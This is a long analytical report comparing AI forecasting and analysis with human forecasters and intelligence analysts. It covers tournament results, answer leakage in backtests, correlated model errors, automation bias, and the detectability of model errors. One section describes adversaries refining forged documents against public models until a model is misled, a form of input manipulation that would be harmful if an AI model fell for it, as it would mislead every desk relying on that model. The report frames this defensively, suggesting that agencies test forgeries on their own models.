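Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's forecasting project, disputes the finding. It sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in humans staying ahead. Its main complaint, in a July 2026 reply titled *Not So Fast*, is that the human side of the comparison stopped in July 2024, while the AI systems kept improving.

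Thirty-nine superforecasters answered ForecastBench's questions once, on 21 July 2024. Today's systems answer different questions, so the Institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. On the 57 market questions they answered that have resolved, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, so they beat the market by 0.017. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 on a later set of questions. The claim that it did better than the superforecasters therefore compares margins over the market from different years.

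Comparing forecasters' margins over the market on two sets of questions works only if the market is equally easy to beat on both. Dominus (2026) checked this in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts. Forecasters usually do better against the market when its price is near 50%, where it is least certain. Adjusting for the mix of prices in the superforecasters' questions changed their margin by only 0.0006, so an easier mix doesn't seem to explain the result. The small number of questions is a bigger problem, because the 95% interval for their margin runs from 0.002 to 0.035.

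Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, on many questions, under tight time limits. Its clients normally get a team of at least 16 who discuss each question and update their forecasts, whereas ForecastBench used no teams and averaged about eight superforecasters per question. The company cites trials in the original Good Judgment Project in which teams beat individuals. ForecastBench may therefore understate what superforecasters can do.

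Metaculus's comparison largely avoids both problems. Its professionals answer new questions every season, at about the same time as the bots, and can discuss them. In July Good Judgment praised these fresh human benchmarks and pointed out that Metaculus's professionals had led by a large margin. That was true of the seasons reported by then, but the spring analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), came out in September, and the summer result in December. The tournaments that best address Good Judgment's objections now show almost no gap between professionals and bots. They still don't test how well people update a forecast over months, because Metaculus scores each forecast as it stands when the question closes.

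The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 baseline. Searches in early December found no results from it.

### How much a copied price is worth

A model could also score well by repeating other forecasters' predictions. ForecastBench shows participants the market price for each market question as it stood ten days before forecasts are due. Its team found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment, which quotes this finding, argues that nobody has checked whether the top systems do the same.

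The company also describes a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. According to its reasoning for one meeting, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment reports that Superforecasters beat the market on these decisions. Before a September 2025 meeting, for example, they put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. This evidence covers one narrow topic, and the test applied the AI system to past decisions, a method with its own problems.

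Dominus calculated what copying would score on ForecastBench, which reports a "Brier Index" of $100 \times (1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}})$. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. The figures below are for market questions in August 2026.

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| the same models, with the price | 68.1 |
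| someone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| someone who copies the price on the day forecasts are due | 72.3 |
| superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The Institute's own test models had very little information about these questions beyond the market price, and they would have scored better by submitting that price unchanged. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

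Copying alone can't explain Cassi's score, which is above even that of the price on the due date. Without the correction, Dominus found that Cassi's and the superforecasters' leads over the market were unlikely to be luck. Dominus thinks it fair to skip the correction for these two because other people had singled them out three weeks earlier. But the Institute singled out Cassi because it was already at the top of the leaderboard, so some of its lead may still be luck.

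The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a market price of 36% was "about right". Cassi and the superforecasters therefore both started from the market and seem to have improved on it slightly. That is useful in practice, but it doesn't show how accurate either would be without market prices.

Published scores from different dates also can't be compared. The superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions was 80.3 in April and 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. Dominus traced the drop to the question pool, which had become harder and shifted the scale.

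### Backtests that leak the answer

Metaculus and ForecastBench ask about events that haven't happened yet, so researchers have to wait to score the forecasts. Backtests are faster. Researchers ask a model about events that have already happened and try to restrict it to information from before them. Several claims that models match the best human forecasters rest on backtests. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the outcomes leak into these tests.

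The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal their answers. For example, a 2025 backtest might include a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have been resolved by 2025 only if she had died. A model that knows the test takes place in 2025 can therefore infer that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that such early resolutions gave away the answer to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and 10% in another.

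Search engines can also reveal later events, even when a search is limited to earlier pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages dated before 2020, the results were about American politics, though the date had no special link to politics until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Another page was dated January 2024 but mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. A model's training data may also run later than its developer says.

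Phan and colleagues reported in 2024 that their system had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. When scores are this close, even a small leak of information about the outcomes can decide the comparison. Metaculus notes that the system scored 0.0999 before a statistical correction that the researchers did not apply to the crowd, and that the result did not hold up on other questions.

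Leakage is a particular obstacle for intelligence agencies because their best records of human accuracy are old. If an agency tested a current model on the 1,514 forecasts that the Canadian unit made between 2005 and 2011, to compare its scores with the analysts', the model's training data would already cover the coups, elections and wars involved. Telling the model to ignore them wouldn't help much, since research that Metaculus cites found that models can't convincingly simulate ignorance. Old assessments could test a model only on events that left no trace in its training data, such as outcomes that remain secret.

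### One model against a crowd

The median of a group's forecasts usually beats most of its members. Suppose three people put an event at 10%, 20% and 60%, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.36, an average of 0.14, while the median forecast scores 0.04. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that ForecastBench compares a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, and thought it fairer to compare one model with one person, or a crowd with a crowd.

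In Metaculus's spring data, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while a team of ten bots scored −1.25. ForecastBench's leading entries have partly closed this gap by combining several models, so Cassi's result is closer to a comparison between two crowds.

A crowd is the right baseline for an agency only if the system would replace several analysts' pooled forecasts. ForecastBench's crowd is too demanding a baseline for a system that would replace one analyst's forecast.

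The human scores may also reflect help from AI, since Metaculus notes that human forecasters, including its professionals, use language models too. It cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved people's forecasting accuracy by 24–28%. In a 2026 tie between professionals and bots, at least some of the professionals therefore probably had help from AI.

### From forecasters to analysts

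The claim that the best forecasters beat analysts by 30% is unsound because the figure comes from comparing a formula with a market, not superforecasters with analysts. So even if bots match the best forecasters, it does not follow that they comfortably beat analysts.

The tournaments show that an AI system can put probabilities on clearly worded questions about public events about as well as people selected for their forecasting skill. Some of an analyst's work, such as using news reports to estimate how likely a government is to call an early election, is nearly the same task that Metaculus's professionals do. An agency has little reason to assume that its analysts would do this better than a good bot unless they have a scored record that suggests otherwise.

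The case is weaker where intelligence work differs from a public tournament. Tournament questions need outcomes that anyone can check, so they favour topics with plenty of public information. A question about a secret weapons programme may depend on three reports from one agent, with no news coverage or market price to start from. The Institute's own models scored 51.5 without a market price, which suggests that models may do poorly on such questions, though these models also had no access to news. Tournament forecasters also rarely face a government that is trying to deceive them, but an adversary may plant reports for analysts or their models to find.

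An agency could remove part of the difference by giving a model the secret reports, but public tournaments can't measure how well the model would use them. It might weigh a doubtful source better than a tired analyst does, or it might treat a planted report like any other document.

Analysts also have to notice which questions matter, whereas tournament organisers write the questions for forecasters and define exactly what counts as a yes. Good Judgment says that AI systems in its trials wrote questions that assumed nonexistent data or left it unclear what would settle them. Good Judgment also sells question writing, so its claim needs an independent test.

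Officials also want to know why something is likely. De Neufville argues that the probability of one outcome is hard to act on without knowing the reasons for it and what would change it. He expects AI to be good at explaining these, because it can answer follow-up questions in detail. The tournaments score only the probabilities, so a bot with good probabilities scores well even if its reasons are bad.

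### Tests on analysts' own tasks

Much of what analysts do is not forecasting, and researchers usually test models on that work by comparing their answers with a set of correct ones. In a study by the research organisation RAND, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems claims about published reports and asked them to sort each claim into one of six categories of truthfulness. The categories separated, for example, claims that a report doesn't support from claims that are partly wrong. A reviewer makes a similar check when asking whether the sources support a draft.

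The systems put 48–54% of the claims in the right category. Random guessing would get about 17% if the six categories were equally common, so the systems had some skill. Abdurahaman and colleagues concluded that such systems might need changes and more testing before anyone relies on them for high-stakes policy work. They also recommended trying newer reasoning models, so the scores may understate what the best systems can do.

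RAND's summary gives no human score for the same task, so the systems can only be compared with a perfect score. If a careful analyst might get 90% right, the systems are far from ready. But the line between "unsupported" and "partly wrong" may be hard to draw, and two experts might agree on only 60% of claims. A score of 54% would then be close to human performance, and the correct answers would be in doubt. To find out, RAND would need people who had not helped write the claims to sort them under the same conditions. Sun and colleagues did something similar by giving their reasoning questions to both people and models.

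Some research does involve people who write intelligence reports. *SmartBook* (2023) presents a system that drafts situation reports, with chapters on topics such as Russian missile attacks. The researchers recruited ten military personnel with one to ten years' experience of writing such reports, and people who had served on Canadian government boards to represent readers. In part of the evaluation, the questions that the system used as section headings were rated for their strategic importance and for the tactical information they could bring out. Such ratings show whether a draft looks useful to a professional, not whether it is accurate, and ten people are too few to establish an error rate for analysts.

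An agency could compare a model's forecasts directly with its analysts' by copying Metaculus's design on its own classified network. It would need to write questions that will resolve within months, hide the analysts' forecasts from the model, and choose both teams by their scores on other questions. About a hundred questions would reveal a gap like the one between professionals and bots in 2025. If the gap were as small as in 2026, the agency would need many hundreds to find out which side was better.

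## Whether model errors are more correlated than human errors

By 2026, teams of bots and teams of professional forecasters were almost equally accurate on Metaculus. Equally accurate methods can still expose an agency to very different risks, because an agency seldom relies on a single judgment. Colleagues, other desks and partner services look at the same question, and the worst mistakes get through when all of them are wrong at once, which happens more often when their errors are more correlated.

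### What correlation does to an average

Suppose $n$ judges each estimate a probability. Each judge's error has a standard deviation of $s$. The correlation between any two judges' errors is $r$, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The error of the judges' average then has a variance of

$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right).$$

Adding judges shrinks only the second term in the brackets. The first term stays the same, much as averaging does not remove a bias that all the judges share. The table shows the effect for judges who typically miss by 20 percentage points ($s = 0.20$).

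| Correlation | Error of one judge | Error of ten judges' average | Error with any number of judges | Independent judges that ten are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.06 | approaches 0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.12 | at least 0.11 | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.18 | at least 0.18 | 1.2 |

The last column is the "effective number" of judges, $n / (1 + (n-1)r)$, where $n$ is the number of judges and $r$ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.8, ten judges are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

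Greater accuracy can make up for more correlated errors. Ten models whose errors correlate at 0.8 would do as well as the ten judges in the middle row if each model typically missed by about 0.13 instead of 0.20.

Correlated errors have a larger effect when it matters whether any desk gets the answer right. Suppose five desks judge yes-or-no questions and each errs 10% of the time, independently. All five will be wrong on the same question once in 100,000 cases ($0.1^5$). If they instead all rely on one model that errs 5% of the time, they will all be wrong once in 20 cases.

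The model makes half as many errors in total, yet it does worse on the rare occasions that matter most. Even if the independent desks simply voted, the majority would be wrong in only 0.9% of cases. The drawback of independence is that the desks would disagree on 41% of questions, and someone would have to settle each dispute.

Real desks are never fully independent, so the example assumes the best case for human analysts. To know which arrangement is safer, an agency needs to know how correlated models' errors are and how correlated people's are.

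### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. One dataset covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

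Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the study controlled for company, design and size. An agency that buys the best model from each of several companies may therefore get fewer independent opinions than it expects.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who use models to rank job applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a model chosen at random from a pool, about 20% got none. Similarly, even if intelligence desks use different models to sift incoming reports, some reports could rank too low at every desk for any analyst to read them.

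The models in that study are old, but newer ones show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Two models that each err on 8% of questions would both be wrong on about 0.6% if their errors were independent, but on nearly 5% if their errors correlated at 0.56. Five weaker open models were right only 66% of the time, but their errors were less correlated, at 0.20.

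Using models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between errors. Across six leading models, errors correlated at 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three Google models.

Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates, which resemble guessing the size of a stockpile. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. Thirty answers from one model were equivalent to 1.1 independent ones, and averaging them cut the typical error by only 1–2%.

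### When the answer key is wrong

Some apparent errors that models share are mistakes in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined the answers of 37 models on a test of more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong answer. Six of those seven questions had a faulty answer key or more than one correct option.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve, because they account for a growing share of the models' apparent errors. If 4% of the official answers on a test of two-way choices were wrong, and each model independently made real mistakes on 4% of questions, each would score about 92%. The wrong labels alone would make the models' apparent errors correlate at about 0.46. The 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured among models of that accuracy could therefore come largely from a small number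 of bad labels.

Flipping up to 10% of the answers at random, to test the effect of bad labels, raised the correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But the test used the weaker models, which were wrong on more than a third of questions, so a few extra false errors would hardly show. It doesn't rule out the problem for the best models. An audit in *Shared Item-Level Error* is more reassuring. It flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly mislabelled, and removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

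### The same questions put to people

Correlated errors among models are an argument for human analysts only if people's errors are less correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) has the most direct comparison. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took three tests of 1,000 items each. In two, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to checking whether a source supports a claim. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had already answered each item, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct.

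The two right-hand columns use correlations. Those for people come from working backwards from Kohli's effective numbers.

| Test | Nine models are worth | Ten people are worth | Correlation, models | Correlation, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence pairs, first set | 2.2 | 5.8 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| sentence pairs, second set | 2.4 | 4.8 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| two explanations | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

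On these tests, models' errors were two to five times as correlated as people's. In the first set, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

The comparison favours people in two ways. First, Kohli had no record of which person gave which answer, so the human figure comes from drawing ten answers per item from the pool. This treats people as interchangeable and independent, unlike analysts who share an office. Second, the correct answer was whatever most people had said, so a model that reads sentences more strictly than most people would be marked wrong repeatedly in the same way. This may have happened, since half of the mistakes on the items that every model missed came from calling something a contradiction when most people had not.

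*RealMath-Eval* (2026) reports a similar result in mathematics. Mistakes in model-written solutions fell into tight clusters of recurring types, while people's mistakes were more varied. This comparison covers the types of mistakes and doesn't show how often two people, or two models, fail on the same problem.

### Forecasts are harder to compare

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) comes closest to testing the work of an analyst. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that had already closed. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, and all three tended to overestimate how likely events were. The correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed the 27% of questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

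Spiro contrasts the 0.77 correlation between models' errors with a typical correlation of 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters. But the human range comes from a 2014 paper on human crowds, not from the 568 questions in Spiro's study. The way Spiro measured error also weakens the comparison. Error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who independently forecast 50% on every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors. Some of the 0.77 thus reflects events that nobody could foresee. Measuring how much would require individual human forecasts on the same questions, but Spiro used only the platform's combined forecast.

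People's forecasts can also be highly correlated. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) cites recent analyses in which a crowd of professional forecasters was only modestly better than one picked at random. In the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's survey of economic forecasters, the crowd's average error is about 20% and a random member's about 22%. If the formula above applies even roughly here, the correlation between the economists' errors is around 0.8, as high as Spiro's figure for models.

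Economists share the same statistics, news and training, much as analysts in one agency share reports. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modeled mathematically why experts agree and found that agreement depends centrally on how correlated their pieces of evidence are. If every available clue points the same way, experts who reason separately will still reach the same answer. So the low correlations in Kohli's tests are probably a poor guide to an office where everyone reads the same cables. None of these studies measured intelligence analysts.

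### What several models can still add

A common remedy for model errors is to ask several models and take the most popular answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. The majority vote did worse than the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 84.3% of answers correct against 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

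The 15 models averaged about 75%, and voting still added nearly ten points, enough to beat 11 of them. Only the four strongest did better, and their votes counted no more than the others'. But correlated errors greatly reduced the gain, since 15 independent voters with these scores would have been right about 98% of the time.

Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group collectively "knows" the answer. The figure doesn't support that, because at least one of fifteen models guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time.

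Some of the shared failures occurred because the models lacked the information they needed. Two of the ten hardest questions were about a government resolution that the models had not been given, and another was about a court ruling too recent for their training data. An analyst without the relevant document would also have failed. Giving a model the document might fix this, but adding more models would not.

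Kohli's panel of nine models never beat its best member by more than 0.2 points on any of the three tests, and did clearly worse on two. In both studies, an agency would have had to know in advance which model was best to use it instead of the panel.

Choosing models for their differences works better than adding more. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tried every allowed way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination used two forecasts from a small model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked third on its own, but removing it lowered the combined score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that removing either one lowered the score by less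 than 0.1 points.

They work for the forecasting company Mantic and picked the best team on the same 113 questions they scored it on, so the size of the gain is uncertain. They explain it with an exact identity. For an event with outcome $y$ and forecasts $p_1$ to $p_n$ whose average is $\bar{p}$,

$$(\bar{p}-y)^2 = \text{average of } (p_i-y)^2 - \text{average of } (p_i-\bar{p})^2.$$

If two models forecast 60% and 80% and the event happens, their squared-error penalties are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The averaged forecast of 70% has a penalty of 0.09, which is 0.01 lower because the two forecasts differ. The averaged forecast's penalty is never higher than the average of the individual penalties, but it can easily be higher than the best model's, as it is here (0.09 against 0.04).

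Douven reached a similar conclusion with 15 models and 254 questions from the play-money market Manifold. A simple statistical procedure used older questions to set each model's weight in a combined forecast. The weights correlated with how independent a model's errors were (0.48) but hardly at all with its accuracy (−0.08). Nine models got negative weights, so a higher probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

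On the 94 questions that closed after every model's training had ended, the weighted forecast had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for a plain average. Even the weighted forecast barely beat always forecasting 50%, so these models, which could not search for news, had little knowledge to combine. Older questions were also a misleading guide to which models to include. On the original 208 questions, the small models' average forecast scored 36% worse than the large models'. On the 94 later questions, the gap was 9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth. An agency that chose its panel by testing models on past events would partly be selecting those that remembered the events.

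Hossain and colleagues found that adding weak models to a panel can make its errors more independent. The correlation between the leading models' errors and the open models' errors was only 0.07, and adding five open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But this didn't make up for the open models being wrong a third of the time. The mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

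*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried to diversify one model's answers to competition mathematics problems by telling it to use a different strategy each time. This did not improve the model's majority vote, and using a more capable model mattered more. For an agency, this suggests spending first on the best available model and then on a truly different one, rather than on many runs of the same model. Combining models can help, as the Metaculus bot teams show, but usually by less than the number of models suggests.

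### Iraq in 2002

Human institutions can also fail as a group. In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee in 2004 and a presidential commission in 2005 traced much of the error to what the agencies had in common.

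Analysts across the agencies assumed that Iraq, which had hidden weapons programmes before, was hiding them again, so they tended to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment. The Senate committee also criticised "layering", in which new assessments built on older ones without carrying over their uncertainty.

The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested almost entirely on one man, an Iraqi engineer in Germany codenamed Curveball. German intelligence passed on his accounts, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency distributed almost 100 reports based on them. American intelligence officers did not question him themselves before the war. A presidential commission concluded that he had made his story up.

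An analyst who saw those reports one by one might have taken them for a hundred separate pieces of evidence. In the formula, $n$ was about 100 and $r$ was close to 1. This is an extreme case of the effect of correlated evidence that Broomell and Budescu describe. More analysts or agencies reasoning independently could not have corrected the false story, because all of them had accepted it as evidence.

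The State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and specialists at the Energy Department doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were meant for enriching uranium. The estimate recorded these dissents. If every agency had drawn its judgment from one model, the estimate would probably have contained no dissent.

The intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons shows that human errors can be as correlated as a single model's, but one case can't show how often this happens. Given the same files, a model might have detected that the reports came from one source, or it might have counted them as a hundred separate confirmations. An agency could test this by giving a model invented reports, some of which share an undisclosed source.

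### Analysts who all consult the same model

Most agencies plan to give models to analysts rather than replace analysts with models. The analysts' errors may then become more alike because they have all seen the same suggestion. Suppose that ten analysts and a model each have a typical error of 0.20. The analysts' errors have a correlation of 0.3 with each other and none with the model's. The table shows what happens if each analyst moves part of the way towards the model's answer.

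| Each analyst moves | Error of one analyst | Correlation between analysts | Error of ten analysts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| not at all | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.122 |
| a quarter of the way | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.104 |
| halfway | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.117 |

Moving halfway to the model's answer is the best choice for an analyst working alone, because the model is as likely to be right as the analyst, but it is too far for the group. The ten analysts' combined estimate is hardly better than it was without the model, and they disagree much less, so they have fewer warnings that something is wrong. An office could avoid this by having analysts write down their own estimates first and adding the model's answer once, at the end, with a limited weight.

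The assumption that analysts' and models' errors are unrelated is optimistic. Models learn from text that people wrote, and Paleka and colleagues point out that a model's training data or search results may include human forecasts. A model that repeats the prevailing view probably gives analysts an opinion they have already seen.

There is limited evidence on whether people's answers drift towards those of models. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. After the release, the combined human forecast moved towards the answers that models later gave, but it also moved towards the truth. Once Spiro allowed for that, the remaining movement towards the models' answers was small and not statistically significant. Forecasts also didn't become more alike across questions.

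The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule out such an effect. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model, so they had good reason to ignore the models, and more reason than a tired analyst with a deadline has. Spiro also used answers from later models than the ones people could consult in early 2023.

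Spiro then compared where people and models went wrong across five subject areas. The human pattern of bias correlated closely with the models' before ChatGPT (0.87) but not afterwards (−0.28). Spiro suggests that the models inherited existing human biases. Five data points are weak evidence, but if Spiro is right, giving analysts a model would tend to strengthen the errors they already make and would rarely correct them.

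### An adversary who finds the error

An enemy can exploit a systematic error more easily than a random one, because a random error is unpredictable. In one of Bradley's experiments, GPT-4o answered each of nine reading questions 1,200 times without seeing the passage they were about. On three of the nine, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. Removing the passage made the task artificial, but the result shows how consistently a model can repeat a mistake.

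An adversary can also test forgeries on a model before using them. Anyone can buy access to the leading commercial models and download many open ones, so a hostile service could write a thousand versions of a forged document and keep the one that a model summarises as the service wants. It can't do this with a particular analyst in Washington, whom it may never have met and who might report the first clumsy attempt. If different companies' models share errors, a forgery that works on a public model may also work on the one an agency uses. The correlations above make that plausible, but they come from ordinary test questions, not forgeries.

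People who favour the human baseline reply that adversaries have always deceived analysts, often by learning their habits. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, Britain controlled the German spies on its territory and used them to convince the German command that the main invasion would come near Calais. The Germans thought several agents were confirming each other's reports, but all of them worked for Britain. In 1998 India hid its preparations for nuclear tests partly by working when American satellites were not overhead. Ordinary reasoning has predictable weak points too. According to *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing a single word in an everyday problem could make both people and models more or less accurate.

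The Allied deception of 1944 shows that human analysts can also be fooled systematically, but it doesn't settle whether fooling models is easier or takes fewer resources. That deception took years of work with real agents, while a forger with a copy of a model can test a thousand drafts in a day. A successful forgery would also simultaneously mislead every desk that uses the model.

The same repeatability helps the defender. An agency can run its own forgeries through its model, find the ones that work, and change the instructions or add a check before an enemy tries them. It could also have a second, quite different model read the most important documents. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that a less capable open model might do this better than another leading one, as long as it only raises questions and doesn't vote on the answer.

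## Whether model errors are harder to detect

Critics of the human baseline think a reviewer, whether a colleague or a second model, is less likely to catch a model's error than an analyst's, because a model's wrong answer can be as fluent and detailed as a right one.

### What reviewers look for

Managers who review an analyst's work rarely have time to redo it, so they look for signs of trouble, such as a vague sentence where a fact should be, a big claim with one thin source, or a hedge that appears in only one paragraph. These signs are useful because people usually find it hard to write in detail about something they don't know. Managers also know the author, and they read a draft on Yemen differently when it comes from someone who has covered the country for ten years than when it comes from a newcomer.

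A language model can write in detail about a subject whether or not it has any information on it. The June 2026 article on generative AI in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-written assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight. When analysts pass such text on, its confident language and orderly arguments can create the illusion that somebody understands the subject. The article makes an argument rather than reporting an experiment, and it gives no figures for how often this happens.

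Suppose 10 of every 100 drafts contain a serious error, and reviewers look closely only at drafts that seem rough. Among analysts' drafts, 6 of the 10 bad ones and 9 of the 90 good ones seem rough. A model's drafts seem rough one time in ten, whether they are good or bad, so reviewers would look closely at only 1 of its 10 bad drafts, compared with 6 of the analysts'.

| 100 drafts from | Drafts that reviewers check closely | Errors in those drafts | Errors in the drafts they wave through |
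|---|---|---|---|
| analysts | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| a model | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Each set of drafts contains ten errors, but the reviewers miss more than twice as many in the model's drafts. A rough appearance helps them spot errors only if it is more common in bad drafts than in good ones. The reviewers could catch the additional errors by checking every claim in the model's drafts against its source, but that would use up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

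Past accuracy is also a weaker guide to a model's reliability than to an analyst's. An analyst who gets five facts about a country's army right is probably right about the sixth, because they learned all six in the same years of study. A model may get the first five right because they appear often in its training data, then invent the sixth.

But human hesitation is an imperfect warning too. The officials in Friedman's survey were often wrong when they felt nearly sure, and they would have sounded confident to a manager. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, people's doubts and the models' stated confidence both gave some information about whether answers were right. But a reviewer sees a model's stated confidence only if someone has asked for it, and finished prose doesn't usually include it.

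### Experiments with bad advice

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss something because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission).

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied errors of commission by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify military aircraft. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little more trusted it too much, and this over-trust levelled off among people with the strongest background in AI.

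That survey ran in 2022, and 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took part in the same experiment in May 2025. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared the cadets with 702 participants from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide, from the shape of a plane's wings and tail, whether it was friendly or enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right and whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still in testing. Everyone completed ten rounds, but the researchers measured automation bias only in the five easier ones, where the picture showed enough to identify the plane.

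| | West Point cadets | Young members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Planes identified correctly in practice, without advice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where the advice was wrong (statistical estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets resisted bad advice better than the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may explain this, but they don't claim to have proved it. The two surveys were three years apart, and people became much more used to AI in that time. The cadets were also far better at the task, while the public scored 52% in practice, about what guessing would produce. The difference in resisting bad advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

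Even 8.3% understates how often wrong advice was persuasive, because it counts only people who gave up a right answer, and those who were already wrong had no reason to change. If participants were as accurate in the real rounds as in practice, then among those who started with the right answer, about 11% of the cadets and 35% of the public gave it up when the AI disagreed.

Kahn and colleagues also report the opposite failure, algorithm aversion, in 44% of the cadets' rounds and 45% of the public's. Those figures look too high, because the AI was right in roughly half the rounds and a 44% rate would mean cadets rejected nearly all of its correct advice. The count seems to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer already matched the AI's and there was nothing to change.

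Cadets changed their answers about as often after a human analyst's recommendation as after an AI's, which is evidence against the idea that people believe advice simply because a machine produced it. The description of the adviser had a larger effect, with cadets switching nearly twice as often when they read that it had undergone extensive testing. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, since a tested system should deserve more of it. But the adviser described as tested was wrong just as often as the untested one, so the description was no guide to its accuracy. Agency staff could likewise defer more to a model after being told it has passed its evaluations, even if it is no more accurate.

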